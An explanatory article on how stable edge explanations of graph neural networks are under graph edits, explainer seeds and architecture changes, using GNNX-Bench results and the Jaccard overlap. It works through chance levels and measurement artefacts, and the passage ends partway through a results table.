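# How stable are explanations of graph neural networks? Changes of edges, explainer seeds and architectures

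## Edge explanations of graph neural networks and the three tests of their stability

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds; in a social network, they are people and friendships. Each node usually has features, a short list of numbers that describe it, such as a code for the type of atom. A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining the node's vector with those of its neighbours. It uses these vectors to predict a label for a single node (node classification) or for the whole graph (graph classification). For example, a GNN might classify nodes to predict which sport a member of a social network will take up, or classify graphs to predict whether a molecule causes mutations in bacteria.

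A GNN's prediction comes without reasons. A post-hoc explainer is a method that identifies the parts of the input that a trained GNN's prediction depends on, usually a small set of edges. For a mutagenic molecule, a chemist would hope to get back the nitro group (one nitrogen atom and two oxygen atoms) and the carbon ring attached to it. But most real-world graph datasets have no such known answers, as Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*. Researchers therefore also check explainers indirectly. They make a seemingly minor change, run the explainer again and see whether it picks out the same edges. Stability is how little an explanation changes under a specified change of this kind, here a change to the input graph, the explainer's random seed or the GNN's architecture.

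### How a GNN combines neighbours

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break one layer of a GNN into three steps. The network computes a message for each pair of neighbouring nodes, aggregates the messages that reach a node, and updates the node's vector from that aggregate and the node's previous vector. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, write the scheme, known as message passing, in one line, here with the layers numbered from the previous one:

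$$h_u^{(k)} = \text{UPDATE}\left(h_u^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}\left(\{h_v^{(k-1)} : v \in N(u)\}\right)\right)$$

Here $h_u^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $u$ after layer $k$, $N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours, and the starting vector $h_u^{(0)}$ holds the node's features. The aggregation must not depend on the order of the neighbours, because a graph does not order them. Each layer carries information one edge further, so after three layers a node's vector depends only on the part of the graph within three steps of it. In node classification, an explainer only has to search the edges in that neighbourhood, since no others can have affected the prediction. In graph classification, every edge is a candidate, because the network pools the vectors of all nodes into one, for instance by taking the mean or the maximum in each dimension.

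A message-passing architecture is the rule by which a GNN combines neighbours' vectors. Four of them matter for the stability tests:

- A graph convolutional network (GCN) sums the vectors of the node and its neighbours, each divided by $\sqrt{|N(u)||N(v)|}$, so that a neighbour with many connections counts for less.
- A graph attention network (GAT) also takes a weighted sum, but learns the weights from the vectors of the two nodes that an edge joins.
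- A graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds up the neighbours' vectors unscaled, adds the node's own vector times $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ learned, and passes the total through a small neural network.
- GraphSAGE summarises the neighbours' vectors, commonly by their mean, and combines the summary with the node's own vector through learned weights.

The same bond can therefore affect the computation differently in two GNNs, even if their predictions agree on every molecule. For example, a GCN scales down messages from a highly connected atom, while a GIN leaves them unscaled.

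### What an explainer returns

Most explainers begin by scoring edges. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021) prefer edges to nodes because messages travel along edges, which brings an edge explanation closer to what the GNN computes. The scores, usually between 0 and 1, form the edge mask. A mask that scores every bond of a molecule is hard to read, so a second step turns the mask into a set of edges. Ying's group dropped the edges that scored below a threshold. The alternative is to keep the $k$ edges with the highest scores, the top-$k$ edge set, where $k$ is the explanation size. This makes explanations equally large and so easier to compare, but it ignores how close the scores are, so an edge with a score of 0.51 may stay in while one with 0.50 drops out. The chosen edges also need not be connected, and in graph classification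 a top-$k$ set can consist of scattered pieces.

What the scores should capture depends on the kind of explanation. A factual explanation is a small subgraph that is enough for the GNN to give the same prediction as on the whole graph. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, a benchmark of GNN explainers, state this as an optimisation problem. With $\Phi$ for the trained GNN and $G$ for the input graph, the explanation is

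$$G_S = \arg\min_{G' \subseteq G,\ \Phi(G') = \Phi(G)} \lVert A(G') \rVert$$

where $A(G')$ is the adjacency matrix, a table of zeros and ones that records which nodes share an edge, and the norm counts its ones. In words: among all subgraphs that preserve the prediction, take the one with the fewest edges.

A counterfactual explanation is a small set of edits to the graph that changes the prediction. The corresponding problem is

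$$G^* = \arg\min_{G' \in \mathbb{G},\ \Phi(G') \neq \Phi(G)} \text{dist}(G, G')$$

where $\mathbb{G}$ contains every graph that one can make by editing $G$, and the distance usually counts the edges added or removed. Strictly, the formula yields the edited graph $G^*$, and the edits are the difference between $G^*$ and $G$. That detail matters once somebody measures overlap.

Factual and counterfactual explanations can pick different edges in the same molecule with the same GNN. Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a molecule that is mutagenic because it contains nitrobenzene, a benzene ring with a nitro group. Factual reasoning may return the whole nitrobenzene structure and some bonds from other carbon rings. This set is sufficient for the prediction, but not all of it is necessary, since including extra bonds doesn't change the prediction. Counterfactual reasoning may return only three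 bonds, which are necessary because removing them breaks the structure, but which would not produce the prediction on their own.

Requiring the smallest subgraph rules out surplus bonds in principle, but nobody can check all the candidates in practice. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) notes that a graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ subgraphs. A molecule with 31 bonds therefore has more than two billion, of which about 44 million have exactly ten bonds. Most explainers instead give each edge a continuous score and improve the scores by gradient descent, which finds a good mask but not necessarily the best one. The definitions also don't guarantee a unique answer, since several subgraphs may tie for the smallest.

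### Six explainers

A transductive explainer runs a new optimisation for each graph it explains. An inductive explainer trains once on a collection of graphs and then scores the edges of a new graph without further training. According to Xie, Huang and colleagues (2022) in *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations*, a transductive method needs a separate explainer for every graph and every prediction task, while an ordinary inductive method needs one per task.

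GNNExplainer's inventors presented it as the first general method for explaining the predictions of any GNN. It is transductive, meaning that it learns a separate mask over the edges of each graph, and optionally another over the node features. It learns these by gradient descent, trying to preserve the GNN's prediction on the masked graph while a penalty keeps the mask small.

CF² is also transductive. Tan and colleagues designed it to find edges that are both sufficient and necessary. One term of its objective rewards a high probability of the original label on the selected edges, another rewards a low probability of that label on the graph without them, and a penalty limits the size of the selection. The parameter $\alpha$ balances the first two terms. Kosan and colleagues set it to 1 in their factual tests, which removes the counterfactual term and makes the method similar to GNNExplainer.

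PGExplainer, by Luo and colleagues, is inductive. It trains one small neural network for all graphs. This network takes the two vectors that the GNN has computed for the ends of an edge and outputs a score for that edge. The method assumes that, given these scores, each edge enters the explanation independently of the others (a Gilbert random graph). It then uses the edges with the highest scores as the explanation.

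TAGExplainer (TAGE), by Xie and colleagues, also scores an edge from the vectors at its two ends, but it trains without labels. One part learns which edges preserve chosen dimensions of the GNN's vectors. A second part uses gradients to find the dimensions that matter for a given prediction, so a single trained explainer can explain predictions for many tasks.

RCExplainer is inductive and looks for a small set of edges whose removal changes the prediction. Bajaj and colleagues train its edge-scoring network on decision boundaries shared by many similar graphs, and they include stability under random noise in their definition of the problem. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) notes that RCExplainer neither adds edges nor changes features. Like CF², it has a balancing parameter, which the benchmark again sets to 1 when it tests factual explanations.

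Unlike the other five, CLEAR outputs a new graph. *CLEAR* (2022) trains a graph variational autoencoder, which compresses a graph into a short code and rebuilds a graph from that code, and steers the rebuilt graph towards another label. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts CLEAR, which generates a complete graph, with RCExplainer, which predicts edges one pair of nodes at a time. CLEAR's graph can be very different from the original. On a set of small molecules that average 16 bonds, Kosan and colleagues found that CLEAR made about 165 edits per counterfactual and RCExplainer made one.

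### Jaccard overlap and the three tests

To say how far an explanation has changed, one needs a number for the agreement between two edge sets. The usual choice is the Jaccard overlap, the number of edges that two sets share divided by the number of edges in either:

$$J(E, E') = \frac{|E \cap E'|}{|E \cup E'|}$$

The overlap equals 1 for identical sets and 0 for disjoint ones. Suppose a molecule has ten bonds, numbered 1 to 10. An explainer first returns bonds 1 to 5 and, after some change, returns bonds 3 to 7. The two sets share three bonds (3, 4 and 5) and together cover seven (1 to 7), so the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. Bonds 8, 9 and 10 are in neither set, so they do not affect the overlap.

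The number looks low given that three of the five original bonds, or 60%, came back. When both sets contain $k$ edges and share $s$ of them, the overlap is $s/(2k-s)$. For sets of ten edges, five shared edges give 0.33, six give 0.43 and nine give 0.82. Exchanging a single edge in one of two identical sets of ten therefore lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.82. The chance level, which is the overlap expected between two randomly drawn sets, also depends on how many edges the graph has.

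Kosan and colleagues use this measure in three tests:

1. They change some edges of the input graph, explain the altered graph with the GNN as it was, and compare the result with the explanation of the original graph.
2. They start the explainer from three different random seeds on the same graph and the same trained GNN, and compare the three explanations in pairs.
3. They replace the GCN by a GAT, a GIN or a GraphSAGE network, explain the new network's prediction, and compare the result with the explanation that the same explainer gave for the GCN.

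The three tests differ in how well they isolate the cause of a change in the explanation. When only the explainer's seed changes, any difference between the edge sets must come from the explainer. PGExplainer, for example, initializes its scoring network randomly and samples random subgraphs during training. Adding an edge can affect both the GNN and the explainer, because it changes the messages that pass through the GNN and gives the explainer another candidate to score. Changing the architecture isolates the cause least. Replacing a GCN with a GAT changes both the aggregation rule and the trained weights, and the explainer has to be run or trained again on the new network. A low overlap in this test may therefore not come from the aggregation rule alone.

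The explainer seed is the random seed used to run the explainer on a fixed, trained GNN, and the model seed is the one used to train the GNN. Changing the model seed gives a different model, which may have learned to rely on different edges, and a good explainer should show any such difference.

Published labels do not always distinguish the explainer seed from the model seed. GNNX-Bench lists its explainer-seed test under "model parameters", meaning the parameters of the explainer. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov report that GNNExplainer's output varies strongly with the random seed, but the seed in their experiment initialises the GNN, so it is a model seed. They also compare scores for node features, such as a node's number of neighbours, rather than sets of edges. Their finding concerns how explanations differ between trained models and does not show how GNNExplainer's output would vary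 if it were restarted on the same model.

### The set-up of GNNX-Bench

GNNX-Bench is the main source of overlap figures for all three tests. Mert Kosan, Samidha Verma and five co-authors from universities in the United States and India wrote it in 2023 and presented it as a poster at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. The tables for explainer seeds and architectures include five of the benchmark's factual explainers: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, TAGExplainer, CF² and RCExplainer. CLEAR appears only among the counterfactual methods.

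Those tables use six datasets, all for binary graph classification. The mean edge counts below are calculated from the benchmark's totals of edges and graphs.

| Dataset | What a graph shows | Label | Graphs | Mean edges per graph | Ten edges as a share of the mean | GCN test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | Molecule | Mutagenic or not | 4,337 | 30.8 | 32% | 0.872 |
| Proteins | Amino acids, with an edge between those less than 6 ångströms apart | Enzyme or not | 1,113 | 72.8 | 14% | 0.842 |
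| Mutag | Molecule | Mutagenic or not | 188 | 19.8 | 51% | 0.925 |
| IMDB-B | Actors who appeared in the same films | Action or romance | 1,000 | 96.5 | 10% | 0.832 |
| AIDS | Molecule | Active against HIV or not | 2,000 | 16.2 | 62% | 0.999 |
| NCI1 | Molecule | Positive or negative in a lung-cancer screen | 4,110 | 32.3 | 31% | 0.824 |

The dataset that Ying and colleagues call MUTAG has 4,337 molecules and corresponds to Mutagenicity in this table. It is not the Mutag dataset in GNNX-Bench, which has 188 molecules.

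The GNNs are small, each with three message-passing layers of 20 hidden dimensions. Each takes the maximum over all nodes to get a vector for the graph and ends in a one-layer classifier. Training runs for at most 1,000 passes through the data and stops early if the result on held-back graphs no longer improves. The explained GNN is a GCN unless another architecture is named. The accuracies in the table are means over ten training runs.

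Kosan's team splits each dataset into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The inductive factual explainers learn from the training graphs, but the reported results cover the entire dataset, so these methods trained on most of the graphs they explain. The team repeated only the sufficiency comparison on the test graphs alone and found similar results. Sufficiency is the share of graphs on which the explanation alone gives the same prediction as the whole graph. This check is reassuring about the quality of the explanations but is weaker evidence about their stability, which could still be higher on the training graphs.

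The factual tables for explainer seeds and architectures use explanations of 10 edges, the size Ying and colleagues used for real-world data. Ten edges are more than half of an average AIDS molecule but about a tenth of an average IMDB-B network, so overlaps on these two datasets are not directly comparable as measures of agreement.

For counterfactual explainers, the benchmark does not fix the explanation size, because the method determines how many edits it needs. The overlap is also measured between the edited graphs rather than between the edits. Suppose an explainer removes one bond from a molecule with 31 bonds, and after a restart removes a different one. The two edited molecules still share 29 of 31 bonds, an overlap of 0.94, although the two explanations have nothing in common. The counterfactual figures in GNNX-Bench are mostly high for RCExplainer, which typically removes a single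 edge, and they are not comparable with the factual figures.

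## Four readings of an explanation that changes

Suppose an explainer picks ten bonds of a molecule, then picks ten again after a restart, and only five bonds are in both sets. The overlap is 0.33, and researchers disagree about what such a score means. Some see a fault in the explainer. Others conclude that the molecule contains several explanations of similar quality and that each run finds one of them. If the GNN has changed too, the low score may be correct, because the new network may rely on different bonds. Any score also depends partly on the measure, since the overlap varies with the number of edges there were to choose from.

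### A defect of the explainer

People use explanations to decide when to trust a GNN, in fields such as drug repurposing and crime forecasting. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, therefore count stability among the properties of a reliable explanation. They take a node $u$ and a slightly altered copy $u'$, made by rewiring a few of the node's edges or making small changes to its features. If the alteration leaves the GNN's prediction alone, it should not change the explanation drastically:

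$$\mathcal{D}(E_u, E_{u'}) \le \delta$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a distance between the two explanations and $\delta$ is a very small constant. In *On the Consistency of GNN Explainability Methods*, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2023) call the same property consistency and describe it as "a key requirement". They measure it with the fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance between graphs instead of the overlap of edge sets. The intuition is that if the prediction hasn't changed, there is nothing new to explain, and a user who gets two different explanations can't tell which to believe.

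The argument is stronger for a restart, because then neither the graph nor the GNN has changed. In *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2022) argue that identical inputs should get identical explanations. Their example is a GNN that classifies the sentiment of sentences, with words as nodes and grammatical dependencies as edges. One sentence, labelled positive, is a prediction that the film *Sweet Home Alabama* won't win any Academy Awards but will definitely win some hearts. GNNExplainer returned "definitely win some hearts" on its first run and "win academy awards" on its second. The second explanation sounds like praise only because the explainer left out the negation.

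Zhao and his co-authors blame the objective of factual explanation, because a subgraph can preserve the prediction for the wrong reasons. The subgraph may be unlike anything in the training data, as when removing bonds leaves an impossible molecule, which makes the GNN's output on it unreliable. Or the GNN may reach the same label through a different pattern from the one it used on the whole graph. An explainer that checks only the label can't detect either problem, so they add a term that compares the GNN's internal vectors for the subgraph and the whole graph. The film example doesn't quite prove their point by itself, since the GNN may really have relied, wrongly, on the words "win academy awards". But an explainer can't be right to give one phrase or the other as the whole explanation depending on the seed.

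When a graph is edited, its explanation should stay the same only if the prediction does. Deleting a single edge can flip the label, as RCExplainer's counterfactuals show, and the explanation should then change. Kosan and colleagues omit the condition of an unchanged prediction when they write that a few added or deleted edges should not affect the explanation. Even when the label stays the same, the GNN may base it on different parts of the graph. If an edit gives a mutagenic molecule a second toxic structure, the label remains "mutagenic", but an explanation that now includes the new structure is not defective.

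### Several explanations of similar quality

Kosan's team found in their seed test that GNNExplainer returned different edges from run to run while its sufficiency hardly varied. They concluded that multiple explanations of similar quality exist, so a single one cannot fully explain the signals in the data. They attributed this to the explainer minimising a non-convex loss. Such a loss can have several low points, and the seed influences which one the search reaches.

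They also removed the explanations from the graphs and retrained the GNN on what was left, and the new GNN still predicted accurately. This is good evidence that the data contain redundant signals, but weaker evidence about the original GNN, which may not have used the signals that the new one learned to use.

The same paper calls for stability as a goal alongside other measures of performance. It suggests that explainers are unstable because they are applied only after training, without information about how the GNN would respond to altered inputs or other seeds. The goal of stability is somewhat at odds with the idea that a prediction can have several equally good explanations. If a molecule has three, an explainer that always returns the same one is more convenient than one that alternates, but it is no more correct, and it hides the other two from the user.

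For symmetric graphs, equally good explanations provably exist. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, discuss 1,4-dinitrobenzene, a benzene ring with a nitro group at each end. Swapping the two groups changes no connection or node feature, so a message-passing GNN gives the same output for an explanation and its mirror image. If one nitro group is enough for the prediction, an explainer that returns one group makes an arbitrary choice, and one that returns both no longer gives the smallest explanation. Xu et al. prove more generally that, unless some minimal explanation is itself symmetric, no rule can return a single minimal explanation and also treat interchangeable parts alike.

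Some symmetry is present in 93.4% of the molecules in Mutagenicity, although this figure counts even small symmetries, such as two oxygen atoms that can trade places within one nitro group. But symmetry accounts for very little of the instability across seeds. Among the pairs of GNNExplainer runs that gave different explanations, only 0.4% differed only by such a symmetry. Any other equally good alternatives must come from redundancy without symmetry, such as two different toxic groups in one molecule, and no theorem guarantees that alternatives of this kind are equally good.

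There can also be several answers because explanations are judged by several measures of quality. *Interpreting Graph Inference with Skyline Explanations* (2025) notes that two measures may conflict, so that no single subgraph is best on both. Its method returns a small set of subgraphs instead of one.

Kosan's and Zhao's groups both accept that several subgraphs can produce the same output, but they disagree on whether producing the same output makes a subgraph a good explanation. A result from Agarwal and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about assuming so. They scored explanations by how closely the GNN's predictions on the masked graph matched its original predictions, for a node and slightly altered copies of it. On most of their datasets, randomly chosen edges scored best. If random edges can score as well as an explainer's choices, two explanations with equal scores need not be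 equally good. Sufficiency is a different test, but it also depends only on the GNN's output.

### A changed model

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the GNN uses. So if two GNNs use different edges, faithful explanations of them must differ, and an overlap of 1 would indicate that the explainer had failed. An explainer that returned the nitro group for every network would look perfectly stable across architectures, but its users would learn nothing about the networks.

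Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) state in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* that an explanation should be sensitive to a GNN's trained parameters. They saved copies of a GCN at different stages of training and compared each copy's accuracy with the quality of its explanations. There is no good reason to expect a network that has learned little to rely on the right edges, so its explanations should be poor. But PGExplainer, and a version of GNNExplainer that keeps the continuous edge scores, seemed to locate relevant edges even when the model was degenerate. Wang's team concluded that these explainers may not be sensitive enough. They also describe an earlier test by Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, who instead damaged the training data by adding noise and permuting labels, then checked whether the explanations got worse along with the models.

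Wang's experiment varies the weights but not the message-passing scheme. By the definition of faithfulness, an explanation should change when a GAT replaces a GCN, but only if the two networks rely on different edges. Kosan and his co-authors lean towards this view when they attribute the low overlaps across architectures to differences in how the networks aggregate messages. Yet they also describe stability across architectures as the hardest "objective", as though a good explainer should achieve it.

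Whether explanations should agree across GNNs depends on what they are for. A chemist who wants to know which groups cause mutations would like the explanations of every accurate GNN to highlight the same bonds. An engineer who wants to know why one particular GNN misclassified a molecule needs to see the bonds that GNN used, even if no other network uses them.

The same reasoning applies in a graded form when the graph changes and the GNN doesn't. In their definition of fairness, Agarwal's group consider what happens when somebody flips a sensitive feature of a node, such as race or gender. The explanation should then change in proportion to the prediction:

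$$\mathcal{D}(E_u, E_{u^s}) \propto f(\mathcal{G}_u) - f(\mathcal{G}_{u^s})$$

where $u^s$ is the node with the flipped feature, $\mathcal{G}_u$ is the part of the graph that affects node $u$, and $f$ gives the GNN's prediction. They propose this only for sensitive features, but one could ask the same of an added edge. An explanation would then count as unstable only if it moved more than the GNN did. Their bound on the instability of plain gradient explanations has a similar spirit, since it rises with the instability of the GNN itself.

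None of this can excuse an explainer that changes its answer after a restart.

### An effect of the measure

Statisticians faced the problem of comparing selected sets well before anyone explained GNNs. In feature selection, an algorithm picks a few useful variables out of many, such as a handful of genes that mark a disease. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, studied a procedure that adds one feature at a time and can select different features when the split between training and test data changes. She regarded a large discrepancy as a sign that something was wrong with the selection, and proposed an index that counts the shared features and corrects for the overlap expected by chance. According to *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024), her index and the Jaccard measure appear to be the two most widely accepted measures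 for comparing subsets.

The datasets in GNNX-Bench show why a correction matters. In an AIDS molecule of average size (16 bonds), any two sets of ten bonds must share at least four, so their overlap cannot fall below 4/16, or 0.25, however unstable the explainer is. In an IMDB-B network of average size, two sets of ten edges can share none.

Explanation size also matters. *Nonnegative Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Parts-based Representations Discovery and Predictive Model Stabilization* (2017) notes that most similarity indices favour large subsets. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares seven stability measures on all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features and finds that omitting the correction for chance strongly affects the assessment. Even so, a standard implementation applies no correction by default, according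 to its manual page, R Documentation's *stabilityJaccard*.

The Jaccard overlap also counts every exchanged edge as a complete disagreement. If one run returns the left nitro group of dinitrobenzene and another returns the right one, the overlap is 0. Biologists have the same problem with genes that have correlated expression. The review *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010) describes a measure that gives credit for an unshared feature if it correlates strongly with a feature in the other selection.

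High overlap between runs can mislead too. Xu and colleagues took one fixed set of edge scores and compared two ways of breaking ties between interchangeable edges. When they always followed the computer's storage order, the overlap between runs was 1. When they drew at random among the interchangeable sets of edges, it fell to 0.80, although the sets were usually equally good. Following the storage order is just as arbitrary as drawing at random, but it gives the same result every time.

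The measure's explanatory power is limited. Two explainers that each return ten edges from the same graphs have the same chance level, so neither graph size nor explanation size can explain a gap between their scores. The parallel with feature selection is also loose for edited graphs. According to the R manual, every dataset in a comparison must contain exactly the same features, but adding an edge to a graph adds a candidate that the original did not have.

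### How the readings combine

Several of these causes can affect the same score. Dinitrobenzene has 16 bonds, including the four to hydrogen. Each nitro group accounts for three, counting its bond to the ring, which leaves ten others. Suppose an explainer must return ten bonds. It first picks the left nitro group and seven of the other bonds. After a restart it picks the right group and seven others, four of which are the same as before. The overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. Three of the six exchanged bonds changed because the molecule has two equivalent groups. The other three changed because the explainer had to return ten bonds and made up the number with some that may hardly matter. Two sets of ten bonds cannot score below 0.25 in this molecule, so the same behaviour would have scored lower in a larger one.

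Changing the architecture adds the GNN's own behaviour to these sources of variation. If an explainer's runs agree only half the time on a fixed GCN, its explanations will also differ between the GCN and a GAT. A similar overlap in both tests is therefore no evidence that the GAT uses different edges.

To tell the readings apart, one has to answer four questions that the overlap leaves open:

1. **What score would chance give?** An overlap of 0.5 means little if random sets from the same graphs reach 0.45, and a good deal if they reach 0.05.
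2. **Does the explanation change more than the model does?** After an edit, one can set the change in the edges beside the change in the GNN's output or internal vectors. A large change in the explanation with almost none in the GNN points to the explainer.
3. **Are the different explanations equally good?** They have to be equally good on the same graph, and on a test that random edges fail. If one of them is clearly worse, the explainer has made a mistake, and the graph does not merely offer a choice.
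4. **Do the two architectures use the same edges?** To find out, one needs evidence that doesn't come from the explainer under test, for example from deleting the same edges in both networks and comparing what happens to their predictions. If both rely on the same edges, differing explanations count against the explainer. If they don't, a faithful explainer should return different sets.

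## What the Jaccard overlap of edge sets measures

An overlap of 0.5 sounds as if half of the edges came back. For two sets of ten edges, it means that about 6.7 of them did. Solving the formula for equally large sets, $J = s/(2k-s)$, for the number of shared edges $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{2kJ}{1+J}$$

With $k = 10$, an overlap of 0.8 corresponds to 8.9 shared edges, 0.5 to 6.7 and 0.18 to about 3. The overlap is not proportional to the number of shared edges. Going from ten shared edges to nine lowers it by 0.18, while going from two to one lowers it by only 0.06.

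Published scores are averages over many graphs, and converting a mean overlap to a number of shared edges gives only an upper limit on the mean number shared. If an explainer returns identical ten-edge sets on half of the molecules and disjoint ones on the other half, the mean overlap is 0.5, but the mean number of shared edges is five. The mean overlap alone doesn't distinguish this explainer from one that exchanges three or four edges on every molecule.

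### The chance level

Suppose an explainer drew its $k$ edges at random from a graph with $m$ edges, and then did so again. Each edge of the second set has a probability of $k/m$ of being in the first, so the two sets share $k^2/m$ edges on average. Inserting this in the overlap formula gives the chance level:

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k^2/m}{2k - k^2/m} = \frac{k}{2m-k}$$

The formula is approximate because it uses the overlap at the average number of shared edges, which differs slightly from the average overlap. For ten edges out of 16, the formula gives 0.45 and the exact value is 0.46.

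The values below are calculated from the mean edge counts in GNNX-Bench at $k = 10$; the benchmark does not report them. The last column shows what the chance level would be if the code stored every edge twice, once in each direction, and counted the copies separately.

| Dataset | Edges shared by chance | Chance level | Chance level if each edge counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 6.2 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
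| Mutag | 5.1 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Mutagenicity | 3.2 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| NCI1 | 3.1 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Proteins | 1.4 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| IMDB-B | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

An overlap of 0.5 is thus barely better than random on AIDS and about nine times the chance level on IMDB-B.

These chance levels are probably a little too low, because graphs within a dataset differ in size. A graph with ten edges or fewer always scores 1, because a ten-edge explanation includes all of it. If half of a dataset's molecules had ten bonds and the other half 22, the mean would be 16 bonds, for which the formula gives 0.45. The true chance level would be about 0.65. AIDS is the most susceptible to this error because its average molecule is not much larger than the explanation. A better method would calculate the chance level for each graph separately and leave out the graphs that always score 1.

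The table includes its last column because GNN software commonly stores an undirected edge as two directed ones. Kosan and colleagues' edge totals for these six datasets count each edge once. In their list, an average Mutagenicity molecule has 30.3 atoms and 30.8 edges, which is about right for a molecule with one or two rings. An average molecule in ogbg-molhiv, another dataset in the same list, has 25.5 atoms and 54.9 edges, which only makes sense if every bond is counted twice.

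So the convention varies within the benchmark's list, and it might also vary in the code that picks ten edges. The formal definition of an explanation suggests ten undirected edges, since under it an undirected graph has half as many edges as its adjacency matrix has ones. But the explainers come from several code bases, which may treat the two directions of an edge differently. The version of GNNExplainer in DIG, a library for graph learning, imports a function whose name suggests that it makes edge masks symmetric, giving both directions the same score, but Kosan's team took GNNExplainer from another repository. If ten directed entries amounted to five bonds, an overlap of 0.5 on AIDS would be well above chance rather than barely above it.

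### The ceiling after a deletion

A test that deletes edges from the graph puts an upper limit on the overlap. Suppose that $d$ of the $k$ edges in the original explanation are among those deleted. The explainer can't return them, so the new set shares at most $k-d$ edges with the old one. If it again contains $k$ edges, then

$$J \le \frac{k-d}{2k-(k-d)} = \frac{k-d}{k+d}$$

If one edge of a ten-edge explanation is deleted from the graph, the Jaccard overlap between that explanation and a new ten-edge explanation is at most 0.82. The maximum falls to 0.67 after two such deletions and 0.54 after three. An explainer reaches these values if it keeps every surviving edge and replaces only the missing ones.

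How often the ceiling applies depends on the size of the graph. In an average AIDS molecule, a single random deletion has a 62% chance of removing an edge from the ten-edge explanation, so the best possible mean overlap is about 0.89. In an average IMDB-B network, the chance is 10% and the best possible mean is 0.98. Small graphs have a higher chance level as well as a lower best possible mean, so the mean overlaps of a random explainer and a perfect one are closer together.

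Adding edges does not lower the maximum possible overlap, because all the old edges are still available. Kosan and co-authors found that an attack that flips edges lowered stability more than random noise did. They explain the difference by the attack's freedom to change any pair of nodes, whereas the random noise only added edges. But flipping an existing edge deletes it, which can lower the maximum possible overlap, so some of the extra drop may come from this limit rather than from greater instability in the explainer. Dividing each overlap by its maximum possible value would remove that part.

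### Whole graphs in place of edits

Because GNNX-Bench compares edited graphs and not the edits, all the edges that neither run touched count as agreement. If one run deletes $a$ edges and another deletes $b$ different ones from a graph of $m$ edges, the two edited graphs share $m-a-b$ edges. Together they still cover all $m$, because each retains what the other lost. The overlap is therefore

$$J = \frac{m-a-b}{m}$$

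and for two different single deletions it is $(m-2)/m$. That gives the 0.94 of the earlier example with 31 bonds, the average in Mutagenicity, but 0.88 for an average AIDS molecule and 0.98 for an average IMDB-B network.

A reported score can also be used to estimate how often two runs choose different edges. If both runs delete one edge from every graph, and choose different edges in a share $q$ of the graphs, the mean overlap is $1 - 2q/m$, where $m$ is the number of edges per graph. On Mutagenicity, two of the three seed comparisons for RCExplainer gave 0.96. With 31 bonds per molecule, $q \approx 0.6$, so the explainer would have picked a different bond in about six molecules out of ten. This estimate is rough because it assumes molecules of average size, and because a score rounded to 0.96 is consistent with any $q$ from about 0.54 to 0.70. Still, the explainer would be much less stable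 than a score of 0.96 suggests.

Kosan's team attribute the high scores to RCExplainer and CF² changing so few edges that the counterfactual graphs stay close to the original and hence to each other. But they take RCExplainer's high scores across architectures as a sign that it is unaffected by the message-passing scheme. On Mutagenicity those scores are 0.94 and 0.95, about what RCExplainer would get if it deleted a different bond for each architecture in nearly every molecule.

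The same artefact distorts comparisons between explainers. CLEAR changes so much of a molecule from the AIDS dataset that only a small part of the result is original bonds, so its overlap of about 0.2 is much closer to a measure of how similar the edits are. The gap in overlap between CLEAR and RCExplainer is therefore partly due to how many edits each makes.

### ECaN, an overlap of the edits

The remedy is to compare the edits themselves. Villia, Gouidis and colleagues (2026), in *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, do so with a measure they call edge consistency after noise (ECaN). They generate counterfactuals for a graph, add noise to the graph, and generate counterfactuals again. With $\mathcal{E}_{i,j}$ for the $j$-th set of edits to graph $i$ and $\mathcal{E}^{\sigma}_{i,l}$ for the $l$-th set of edits to its noisy copy,

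$$\text{ECaN} = \frac{1}{x}\sum_{i=1}^{x} \max_{j,l} \frac{|\mathcal{E}_{i,j} \cap \mathcal{E}^{\sigma}_{i,l}|}{|\mathcal{E}_{i,j} \cup \mathcal{E}^{\sigma}_{i,l}|}$$

When an explainer produces several counterfactuals for one graph, ECaN uses the pair that agrees best. It averages over only the $x$ graphs for which at least one counterfactual of the noisy copy changes the prediction in the same way as a counterfactual of the original.

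The noise is mild. Villia's team add or remove 4% of the edges and slightly disturb the features of 4% of the nodes, which in graphs of this size usually means one edge or one node. They use seven datasets. Four are synthetic and consist of random graphs with a small pattern attached, such as a five-node cycle. BBBP contains molecules that do or don't cross the blood-brain barrier, and there the team only removed edges. Twitter and Graph-SST5 contain sentences labelled by sentiment. The results for five of the methods are:

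| Dataset | GCFExplainer | CF² | RSGG-CE | GIST | DR-CFGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| BA-2Motifs, 3 classes | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| BA-3Motifs | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
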